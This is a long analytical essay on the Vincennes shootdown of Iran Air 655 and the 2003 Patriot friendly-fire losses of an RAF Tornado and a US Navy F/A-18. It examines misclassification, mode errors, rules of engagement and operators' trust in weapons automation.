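Timing is a bigger problem for the track-number swap as an explanation. The A-6's track disappeared from Vincennes's system 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, so by about 10:23:45 at the latest. According to Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Rogers stopped receiving accurate altitude reports at almost exactly that moment. The tactical information coordinator, who then kept reporting a descent, also remembered the track number changing. The swap may well have led some of the crew to think the aircraft was fast and descending, but it is a poor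 explanation for his reports in the last half minute. *The Vincennes Incident* (Roberts and Dotterway, 1995) is more careful, and presents the swap as one possible explanation for the confusion.

Fogarty suggested a simpler mistake: either the coordinator called out distances that others heard as altitudes, or he confused the two on his display. This is plausible because the aircraft was at 12,370 feet when it was 12 miles away, so "twelve, eleven, ten" could have sounded like thousands of feet. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away.

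Some witnesses may have formed their memories of lower altitudes after the event. Several recalled the aircraft being at 7,800 feet at or shortly before missile launch. According to the recordings, it had climbed past that height while still more than 25 miles away and returned to it only as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

The investigation put most weight on psychology. Fogarty asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's medical corps, who arrived after the formal hearing had closed. They proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced that an event is happening distort new information to fit it without realising. The coordinator believed an F-14 was approaching and ignoring warnings, so he expected it to descend and attack. He also thought the anti-air warfare coordinator was weak and inexperienced, and began to act as a leader himself,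 eventually shouting his reports.

Scenario fulfillment is probably a better explanation of why nobody corrected the error than of how it began. The idea is hard to test afterwards, because almost any misreading that fits a crew's fears could count as an example. But the crew had an F-14 in mind from 10:20, three minutes before the wrong altitudes reached Rogers, so a misheard number or another aircraft's data would have seemed to confirm it.

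### A different judgement aboard USS Sides

Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes, and its crew had heard the same F-14 report. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, ordered radio warnings and pointed a missile-control radar at the aircraft. A fighter pilot would probably have noticed the radar and reacted, but this aircraft flew on. It was climbing and emitted none of the radar signals typical of an F-14.

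The US Department of Defense records that Carlson judged that the aircraft was not a threat, partly because it would not pass close to *Sides* and the F-14 had little ability to attack ships. Cox goes further, writing that Carlson judged it to be an airliner. Two of Carlson's sailors identified it as a civilian flight and remembered telling the officer in charge of the operations room, who did not recall hearing them. The US Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, which is critical of Rogers, stresses Carlson's view that the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft.

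Carlson never told Rogers that he doubted the F-14 report. According to Cox, he assumed that an Aegis cruiser would have better information than he had. Vincennes's computers did hold the correct altitude and IFF code, but Carlson's confidence in the equipment led him to overestimate what its operators knew. His calmer judgement shows that the report could be doubted at the time, using information available to both ships. It does not prove that Rogers's crew could easily have reached the same judgement, since Sides was not manoeuvring in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading straight for it.

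### Who was to blame, and how much was the machine's fault?

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had performed excellently and "functioned as designed", and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. But the design made some of that data hard to use. The large screens in front of Rogers and his advisers could not show altitude in real time, so they had to read it from small displays on individual consoles. Fogarty recommended considering an option to show altitude on the large screens, and looking for a way to make the IFF gate follow a selected track. Crowe also wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

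The senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent had mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report "may have been pivotal" and gave Lustig a letter of censure for passing on information without checking it. Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have determined the decision to fire, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the letter withdrawn. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that Carlucci said the crew's errors were "not crucial to the fateful decision". He and Crowe put most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle.

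Critics of the official verdict pointed to events before the last few minutes. According to Cox, some naval officers, including captains of other ships at the scene, thought Rogers's aggressiveness had forced him to decide so quickly. The first public version of the report left out Vincennes's entry into Iranian waters, and Crowe had told the press that the ship was in international waters, which he later admitted was incorrect. Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, warned against treating the engagement as exceptional.

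Carlucci argued in the crew's defence that even without the F-14 report, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile", and the crew would have treated it as a potential threat. Their standing orders required positive identification before they declared an aircraft hostile and fired, unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. But if a crew could infer hostile intent from a direct approach and radio silence, the orders protected an unidentified aircraft little more than weapons free would have. Crowe wrote that Rogers was entitled to connect the aircraft with the gunboats "until proved otherwise". A pilot who did not hear the warnings, or did not realise they were for him, had almost no way to prove otherwise.

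Fogarty recommended leaving the rules of engagement unchanged. He also wanted the United States to tell Iran that American ships would presume aircraft flying to or from Iran over the Gulf harmless only above 25,000 feet. Flight 655 had clearance to climb to only 14,000 feet. Helicopters and small aircraft that could not fly above 25,000 feet would have a separate procedure. Crist rejected the proposed message, saying the matter was already being handled through the International Civil Aviation Organization.

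Requiring a human decision to fire did not protect Flight 655, because the people making that decision had the wrong information and little time to check it. A fully automatic Aegis might not have spared the airliner either. The computers had the right altitude and civilian code, but Crowe pointed out that the system could not identify an aircraft's type, and Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent civilian codes. If the crew had entered a rule to fire on any "assumed enemy" that kept approaching and ignored warnings, Aegis could have shot down Flight 655 without anyone misreading its altitude.

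## The RAF Tornado shot down by a Patriot battery, March 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was coming in to land, killing both men aboard. Unlike the crew of USS Vincennes, who knew their target was an aircraft, the Patriot crew mistook theirs for an anti-radiation missile homing on their radar. They had permission to fire at such a missile without asking anyone.

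### A Patriot battery and its job in Iraq

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and a group of missile launchers. The crew sit in the control station, watch the tracks on their screens and decide how to respond. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes an Air Force controlling authority above the battalion that grants permission to fire. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

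Patriot's role in this war was to stop short-range ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Patriot can also shoot down aircraft, but it had "no assigned air defense role", though batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The United States deployed up to 40 batteries and its allies 22. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties through the airspace these batteries monitored.

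### From descent to launch

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry. ZG710 was the second of a pair of Tornados returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. On re-entering Kuwaiti airspace, the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams, ran through their checks and noted that the IFF switches were in the correct positions. Main then began the descent. McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), describes this as a combat landing, in which a pilot stays high until close to the runway and then dives.

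The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had successfully engaged one the day before, according to FlightGlobal (2004), and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. A symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, at 02:48 local time, and killed both of its crew before either could eject.

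The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, reports that three minutes passed between the classification and the aircraft's destruction. This does not necessarily contradict the British figure, which covers only the time for the decision.

The British summary attributes the launch to the crew but does not specify the system's mode. The Cove describes an officer in the control station who held engagement authority and relied entirely on the system's recommendation, which sounds like semi-automatic mode. The Defense Science Board called Patriot operations across the whole war "largely automatic". In either mode the crew had a chance to prevent the launch, but they believed a missile was about to hit them.

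### Why the computer classified an aircraft as a missile

Patriot's computer classified a track as an anti-radiation missile from its flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, which fly in different ways. ZG710 met them as it started descending towards the runway. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that Patriot's targeting was "so generic that many coalition aircraft could meet its engagement criteria".

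McCarthy writes that the crew could have typed in tighter criteria by hand if the battalion had told them to, even over a voice radio. But few people in Patriot units knew much about these settings. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a U.S. Army paper on the lessons of the war, lists as a problem the "minimal" general knowledge of Patriot's start-up data and of how those data affected the air battle. Without that knowledge, a crew would find it hard to question a classification.

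Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had neither corrected the fault nor included it in operator training. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre for this account.

The IFF challenge was a poor check on the computer's classification of the aircraft as a missile, because the lack of a reply had already helped to produce that classification. The Cove reports that the battery challenged the track again, but a second missing reply from the same broken equipment added almost no information. The board found that a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented both the classification and the launch.

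In this war, the lack of a Mode 4 reply was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. With so many friendly flights, even a rare error was likely to occur at least once. If the system had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 sorties would have produced about four false alarms.

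### What the wrong label changed

The missile label put ZG710 under different rules from those for aircraft. With the correct label, it would have been treated as an unidentified aircraft descending near a coalition air base, and the battery had no mission to shoot at aircraft. The crew would probably have had to refer the track to a higher headquarters, which might have known that two Tornados were due.

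| | Labelled as an aircraft | Labelled as an anti-radiation missile |
|---|---|---|
| Was it the battery's job to engage it? | No | Yes, in self-defence |
| Who could permit a shot? | A higher authority, unless the aircraft attacked | The battery |
| What did a missing IFF reply suggest? | An enemy, or a friend with a fault | Nothing unusual, since missiles do not reply |
| What did the crew risk by waiting? | Little, unless it was about to attack | A hit on their radar |

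The computer labelled the Tornado a missile, and that label determined which of their existing orders the crew applied. The usual argument for letting a battery decide on its own whether to fire at missiles holds only if the label is right. Here the wrong label gave the crew authority to fire without asking a higher headquarters, which might have caught the mistake.

According to The Cove, the battery was at weapons tight. The British summary does not mention a weapons control status, and a stricter one would probably not have saved the Tornado, because self-defence is permitted even under weapons hold. The outcome depended more on how much evidence the crew needed before they could treat a track as an attack on themselves. The board concluded that the rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft in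 self-defence. A stronger rule might have required further evidence, such as a report from another radar, in addition to the computer's label and a missing reply.

### Missing links and a silent transponder

This battery would have struggled to get such a report. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links. The Ministry of Defence calls this autonomous operation, although the battery was not completely out of contact.

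McCarthy points out that the data link would normally have supplied IFF codes, identifications from other radars and a wider picture of the air battle. He thinks the voice relay was too slow to help in the minute available, which is plausible, though he infers it from the official reports and not from new testimony. He also describes letting the battery operate this way as a deliberate decision to protect the troops at nearby Camp Doha from missiles. The board thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. According to The Cove, the other Tornado's IFF was working, so a crew who knew the two were flying as a pair would have had good reason to doubt the missile label.

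The battery also lacked codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, and McCarthy calls Mode 1 a double-check on Mode 4. Having the codes may not have made a difference, because the board's best explanation for why the Tornado did not respond was a power supply failure. If that failure disabled the whole IFF system, the aircraft could not have answered in Mode 1 either.

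Main and Williams did not know about the fault. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working. An RAF missile unit that regularly challenged departing aircraft did not report a problem. Yet the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any IFF challenge during the mission, and it learned that some power failures did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for returning without IFF, but a crew who thought their IFF was working had no reason to use it. The board also judged the written instructions on the subject misleading. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that a controller challenge every aircraft after take-off and confirm the reply, and that the cockpit warning cover every kind of failure.

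The Tornado's route also put it in danger. ZG710 followed the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem, but whoever wrote them had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or which way their missiles would probably fly. The board found a breakdown in planning and communication, even though the land and air commands had liaison officers at each other's headquarters. At the inquest in 2006 the coroner, Andrew Walker, called the deaths "entirely avoidable". BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) reports that he criticised the decision to put the battery so close to a busy flight path.

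Walker also found that the Patriot crew had been inadequately trained. The Ministry of Defence describes them as "fully trained", but adds that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the crew had completed training that did not prepare them for this situation.

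### "Perceived self-defense"

US Central Command announced in May 2004, on the same day that Britain published the board's findings, that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. It attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) adds that the investigators found no negligence and that nobody faced charges or discipline.

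Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado while "following its self-defence rules of engagement". But he listed those rules among the causes of the accident, along with the transponder and the wide classification criteria. In the American statement, compliance is mainly a reason not to blame the crew. That is fair to the crew, but the British findings are more useful, because another crew following the same rules could have killed two more people.

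The word "perceived" also doesn't explain why the crew thought they were under attack. Their display showed a missile and they believed it, whereas some of the sailors aboard Vincennes apparently misread theirs. Hawley, who is very critical of how the Army used Patriot's automation, still calls the shot "a permissible self-defense engagement" against what the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile.

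### What waiting might have cost

The board found that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed. This makes sense because a missile homing on a radar keeps heading for it, while an aircraft going to land elsewhere eventually turns or levels off. The summary does not give the length of delay needed, and the crew had only a minute. They had also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

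Engaging quickly made sense against some of Iraq's weapons. The Army command in charge of Patriot reported that crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage a FROG-7, a short-range missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. A FROG-7 that got through could have killed the troops the battery was there to protect. An anti-radiation missile mainly threatened the radar, and an American pilot soon fired one at a Patriot battery.

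On Monday 24 March, an F-16 was flying about 30 miles south of Najaf, in Iraq, when a Patriot radar locked on to it. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile and damaged the radar. (FlightGlobal dates the attack to 25 March, when Central Command announced it.) Nobody was hurt because, a US defence official explained in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003), the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports instead, without citing a source, that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic.

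The attack suggests that waiting a little longer before firing at a supposed anti-radiation missile would have been more likely to lose the Army a radar than a crew. One hit that hurt nobody does not prove that the next would hurt nobody, and a battery without a radar cannot defend anybody against ballistic missiles. But friendly aircraft flew thousands of sorties for every ballistic missile that the batteries engaged, so the risk was worth taking.

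The F-16 pilot made a mistake similar to the Patriot crew's. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile system. A radar lock can be the last warning before a launch, and other coalition aircrews also feared one. The historian Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, wrote that several had to manoeuvre hard, release chaff to confuse the radar, and call the airborne controllers to make a Patriot battery break its lock.

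## The US Navy F/A-18 shot down by a Patriot battery, April 2003

Ten days after a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning from a mission over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. By then commanders had added a safeguard meant to ensure that someone took a second look before Patriot fired. An officer's order removed that safeguard, though by Hawley's account he meant the order only as preparation.

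### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado shootdown, crews left Patriot's software in automatic mode but switched their launchers to standby. The software could keep tracking and sorting targets, but it could not fire until someone returned at least one launcher to ready.

Semi-automatic mode would also have required a person to approve every launch. But Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too fast and complex for that mode, and Patriot's main job was to intercept ballistic missiles. Automatic mode gave crews few chances to influence an engagement, so commanders improvised one using the launcher status.

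Group Captain Simon Dobb, a British commander, said the Americans had re-evaluated Patriot's rules of engagement, and UPI quoted him as saying "there is no danger of inadvertent engagement." Patriot was still one of White's main concerns. In his last email home, he described the air routes that prevented collisions and kept aircraft away from the Army's batteries.

### From a false missile to a real launch

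Early on 2 April, White and his squadron commander were flying south in two F/A-18Cs after a bombing mission. Near Karbala they came within range of an Army Patriot battalion, 5-52, which was protecting the advance on Baghdad against an expected chemical attack. According to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, an American early-warning aircraft was tracking both jets as friendly. The Patriot battalion was also tracking them, but as unknowns, and nobody had matched its tracks with those from the early-warning aircraft.

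US Central Command released a summary of its investigation in December 2004. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that one battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command post, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front reported a missile heading for its position. The reports made operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

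The agreement between the two radar reports may have been much weaker evidence than it seemed. *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false ballistic missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". If this happened to White's jet, the second report was not an independent check, because the second radar had helped cause the error.

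Hawley writes that the tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. CNA describes the same sequence and places the automatic engagement a few seconds after the order.

White radioed that he had seen two missiles launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that he tried to evade them, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds. Searchers recovered his body from a lake on 12 April.

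The Washington Post's summary, in which the command post orders the launch of two missiles, makes the decision sound deliberate. NBC News quotes Central Command as saying that the command post "ordered the targeted battery to launch status and two Patriot interceptor missiles were launched." This wording fits Hawley's account better, although it leaves open whether a person or the software fired.

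Press reporting that predates the official summary also supports Hawley's account of the order. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, drew on unnamed Army sources and his own time with the battalion before the shootdown. His sources said an officer at the command post told Echo Battery to bring its launchers to "operate", another name for ready. In Riggs's words, this "cocked the gun" for an automated launch.

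### A misread jet or a ghost?

Central Command, the Defense Science Board and CNA all say that Patriot classified the jet as a ballistic missile, as does Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Ten years later, Hawley wrote that electromagnetic interference had created a false track where there was no missile. The two accounts could describe the same event, since the ghost tracks in *Machine Failing* started with radars following a real aircraft.

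Riggs reports that operators could press a tab to see whether a target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. This check would have exposed the mistake if the system had misclassified the jet, but if the system was following a ghost track, the computer might have shown the speed of a missile.

A false track would not by itself explain how interceptors aimed at it hit a real aircraft. Hawley suggests that the PAC-3, the newest Patriot interceptor, hit White's jet because it turns on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker would have searched for the ballistic missile and found the jet instead. This is plausible, but figures from the time make it uncertain that the interceptors were PAC-3s. Boese reported in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that crews had fired four PAC-3s at two Iraqi missiles. A week after White's death, the head of the Missile Defense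 Agency told senators that crews had launched four PAC-3s in total. Unless that total excluded friendly-fire shots, crews had fired all four at the Iraqi missiles and none at the F/A-18.

Patriot crews, including some in this battalion, had seen plenty of false missile tracks by April 2003, though *Machine Failing* treats them as relatively unpredictable during development. In Kuwait, before the invasion, Riggs watched soldiers study what looked like an incoming ballistic missile until an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in and shouted "Don't shoot!" The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An internal Army report also recorded that a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the war, and that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

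### Why an order to get ready worked as an order to fire

To launch, Patriot needed a track that counted as a target, permission to engage, and a launcher at ready. Automatic mode supplied the permission in advance. Once the false missile qualified as a target, only the launcher status still prevented a launch.

The table assumes that the software already has such a target.

| Software mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers at ready |
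|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | No launch until an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch, unless an operator stops it |

The tactical director's order moved the battery from the left-hand column to the right. In semi-automatic mode, this would only have been preparation. Under the division of work described in slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), the battery's tactical control officer would still have had to decide whether to engage, and an assistant would have had to fire the missile. In automatic mode, the order removed the last barrier to firing.

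Because of the safeguard, ordering the launchers to "ready" amounted to deciding to fire, though the word suggested that the decision would come later. Any second check of the target therefore had to happen before the order. CNA found that the operator had not examined the track information by then and had not been following the available information that identified the jets as friendly. Riggs's sources said the missiles launched before anyone could check the target's data.

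### Which kind of mode error was it?

In the early 1980s the psychologist Donald Norman described mode errors as actions that suit one mode of a device but have a different effect in the mode it is in. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline cockpits in the 1990s, distinguished between errors of commission, in which a person does something that is wrong for the current mode, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to intervene because the automation is doing something they did not expect.

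The order to ready the launchers was an error of commission. An error of omission may have followed, since anyone who thought "ready" was only a preparatory step had no reason to stand by to stop a launch.

Hawley leaves open whether the tactical director did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot, under pressure, what readying the launchers would do. A clear display of each battery's mode might have been enough if he did not know, but if he forgot, he would have needed a warning when he gave the order. The arrangement was at most ten days old, so he may instead have known both settings but never worked out their combined effect.

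Norman advised marking modes distinctly and using different commands in different modes, so that a command given in the wrong mode does no harm. For Patriot, the most useful display would have warned that a battery would immediately engage a particular track if its launchers went to ready. The warning would have had to reach the battery as well as the command post, because the battery's crew carried out the order to bring the launchers to ready.

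An interlock, which blocks an action until a condition is met, would have been safer than a warning that a frightened crew might miss. Designers could have made putting the launchers on standby switch the software to semi-automatic mode and keep it there until someone deliberately restored automatic mode. Or they could have made the software put an "engage hold" on every track that appeared while the launchers were on standby, so that an operator had to release each one. Patriot already had the engage hold function, but a crew had to realise that they needed it.

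Both interlocks would have taken time, and a few seconds could matter against several real missiles. But commanders had already accepted a delay by putting the launchers on standby. One more step would have lengthened that delay only slightly and given the crew the second look that commanders wanted.

White might have died even if firing had required an operator's permission. Two batteries and the command post believed that a missile was seconds from impact, so the operator could well have given it. But there is some evidence that a little more time would have helped. According to Riggs's sources, Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw the other F/A-18's track change from unknown to ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they were further from the front and had time to examine the flight data. They held fire, and the second pilot returned safely to the carrier.

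A simulated test described by UPI also found that waiting 60 seconds before firing would cut the likelihood of friendly fire by 86 per cent, without letting any more hostile aircraft through. That result applies to aircraft, however, and a crew that thinks a ballistic missile is about to hit it will not wait that long.

### Violated procedures and a recommended reprimand

Central Command concluded that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated." NBC News reported that the summary gave no further detail. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted."

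Hawley describes a harsher verdict from an Army board of inquiry, which recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not terminating the engagement. Central Command criticised how the battalion readied its launchers before launch, whereas the board criticised the tactical director's inaction after launch. The board's recommendation does not contradict the spokeswoman, because the Army could have declined to follow it.

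Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that evidence was clearer at the time than it was. He argued that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do, and he doubted that those who launched knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18. He is probably right about the reprimand, because the tactical director had only a few seconds before impact to realise that his order had caused a launch, doubt a track that two batteries had reported, and get the missiles destroyed in flight.

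This defence does not answer Central Command's criticism, because a rule that required a check before readying the launchers would have been clear beforehand. But it is hard to judge how serious the violation was without knowing which procedures Central Command meant. The tactical director may have ignored a rule written for the standby arrangement, or an older one that no longer suited it.

The Defense Science Board warned that investigators often lacked the data to establish exactly what caused the war's friendly-fire incidents. Riggs reported that none of 5-52's electronic data recorders was working. The evidence for what the tactical director said and intended therefore depends heavily on recollections. Hawley had read documents from the boards of inquiry but was not present at the shootdown.

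White's father, a former Air Force pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible. He was angrier that nobody had warned pilots about friendly aircraft appearing on Patriot screens as missiles.

### The Air Force withdraws permission to fire

After the second shootdown, Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon head of testing, argued that crews who could not tell a missile from an aircraft needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". His remark appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

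The Air Force had operational control of the Army's Patriot units, and by Hawley's account it took away their engagement authority, even in self-defence. Patriot crews could then fire only when the Air Force's controlling authority specifically authorised it, a stricter rule than weapons hold.

Both aircraft had been wrongly labelled as missiles, which let the Army fire on them without asking the Air Force. The restriction prevented this from happening again. It barely weakened the defence against Iraqi aircraft because, according to UPI, none took off during the war.

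The decision could have severely weakened the defence against ballistic missiles. Crews had about 90 seconds to respond to a FROG-7 missile, and in that time they now also had to send a request to the Air Force and get its reply. Hawley thought this was often impractical and wrote that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight".

Nobody found out how much harm the new default would have done in an attack, because Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage. Hawley attributes this to luck. Patriot did not fire again in that war.

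The National Interest gives another account of the restriction besides Hawley's. It reports that commanders barred crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF because it was more reliable. A ban on automatic modes would have dealt with the mode confusion directly and still let batteries defend themselves.

Riggs's sources also said that Echo Battery still had authority to fire the next day, when it lost contact with the command post and its radar showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. Its officers did not trust the display and held fire, and the sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. The Air Force may have imposed its restriction later than that, the order may not have reached Echo, or the restriction may have been narrower than Hawley describes.

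The Army later made it easier for crews to ask permission to fire. *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (U.S. Army, 2004) describes satellite radios that gave battalions voice and data links to the higher headquarters responsible for identification and engagement. Hawley adds that the Army changed Patriot's chain of command to increase oversight of firing decisions.

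In January 2017 Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force retained engagement authority for any Patriot shot. That is much stricter than the joint doctrine published the same year, but both accounts may be accurate. The doctrine describes what commanders can delegate, and they can delegate less in a particular operation.

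## Why Patriot crews trusted the automatic mode

When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. By 2003 crews were leaving Patriot in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the Army had taught them to trust the system's classifications. Hawley, who had warned against this a decade earlier, called the two shootdowns that spring "incidents waiting to happen".

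### A mode designed for nuclear war

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor once told Hawley that the logic for automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles. Once somebody authorized Safeguard to begin, its computers ran most of the battle. This was reasonable for a system meant to hit warheads at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft, in a war so destructive that a mistaken launch would hardly matter.

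Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly fighters. Hawley calls its automatic logic "brittle", meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably. Automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement without stopping it.

Hawley worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it, and early results suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. The mode stayed in the system because Safeguard's logic was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. Some people in the Army wanted to make automatic the normal mode anyway.

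From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot for a new role, intercepting short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage every step of an engagement. When Iraq fired Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to the automatic mode.

Analysts still dispute how many Scuds Patriot hit in the 1991 Gulf War. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student project at MIT, quotes the physicist Theodore Postol's view that the true interception rate may have been zero. The Army considered Patriot a success and, by Hawley's account, became complacent. It paid little attention to anecdotal reports that Patriots in automatic mode had nearly fired on friendly aircraft. After the war it assigned less experienced crews and shortened their training.

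In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning that the Army was heading for trouble, but he could not persuade the people who developed Patriot and its training. After the 2003 shootdowns, a senior specialist on the Army's investigating team told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley is the main source for this history, which vindicates him, but the Army's board of inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised how the Army had trained crews to use the automation.

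Crews also had a sensible reason to prefer a mode that fired quickly. Bertuccelli suggested that they kept using automatic mode, even though the radar sometimes showed false targets, because one possible error was much worse than the other. Failing to fire at a real missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If a missed missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot ten, a crew trying to minimise deaths should fire at any track with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being a real missile. This argument is reasonable for a ballistic missile that may carry a chemical warhead. It is much weaker for an anti-radiation missile, which the Tornado was mistaken for, because such a missile mainly threatens the radar.

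### The Patriot Vigilance project

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators vigilant. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." According to Hawley, Vane worried that operators did not take in what their displays showed and had an "absolute trust in automation".

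Vane made the request because two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war, or 18 per cent, had shot down friendly aircraft. The other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The 18 per cent is a share of the targets Patriot engaged, and the chance that it would shoot down a passing aircraft was far smaller.

The percentage also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If crews had engaged 100 Iraqi missiles and made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been about 2 per cent, even though they would have handled friendly aircraft no better. With only 11 engagements, the figure is very imprecise, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent.

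Official boards had already reconstructed the shootdowns in detail. Vane wanted to know how the Army's air defence branch had got into a position where they were almost inevitable. Over the summer and autumn of 2004, Hawley's team read the boards' documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train and operate. They briefed Vane in October on a causal model, which runs roughly as follows:

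1. Designers automated many of the operators' tasks and left them to deal with whatever the system could not handle. The designers paid little attention to what those remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train them.
2. Developers looked for technical remedies for the misclassifications seen in operational tests, including more artificial intelligence, but did not fully fix them, and crews' training and procedures did not cover those that remained.
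3. After 1991, Patriot units encouraged crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". Crews went on believing that it would not confuse aircraft with missiles.
4. Crews practised air battles much as they practised setting up their equipment, by repeating fixed drills. Their assessments tested only those drills, so crews who passed thought they were ready for combat.
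5. The Army tended to put inexperienced people in the control stations of batteries and battalions.

Hawley argues that these conditions had made automation bias likely by the time the war began, and he avoids placing too much blame on the operators. The Army's board of inquiry wrote more bluntly that Patriot was "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

The model is plausible, but Hawley's team worked backwards from two failures to build it. The Army also trained the crews of Alpha and Echo batteries, who held fire that April when their displays labelled what were probably friendly aircraft as missiles. Training and culture made uncritical trust more likely, but crews could still question the system when they had time or when the display looked absurd.

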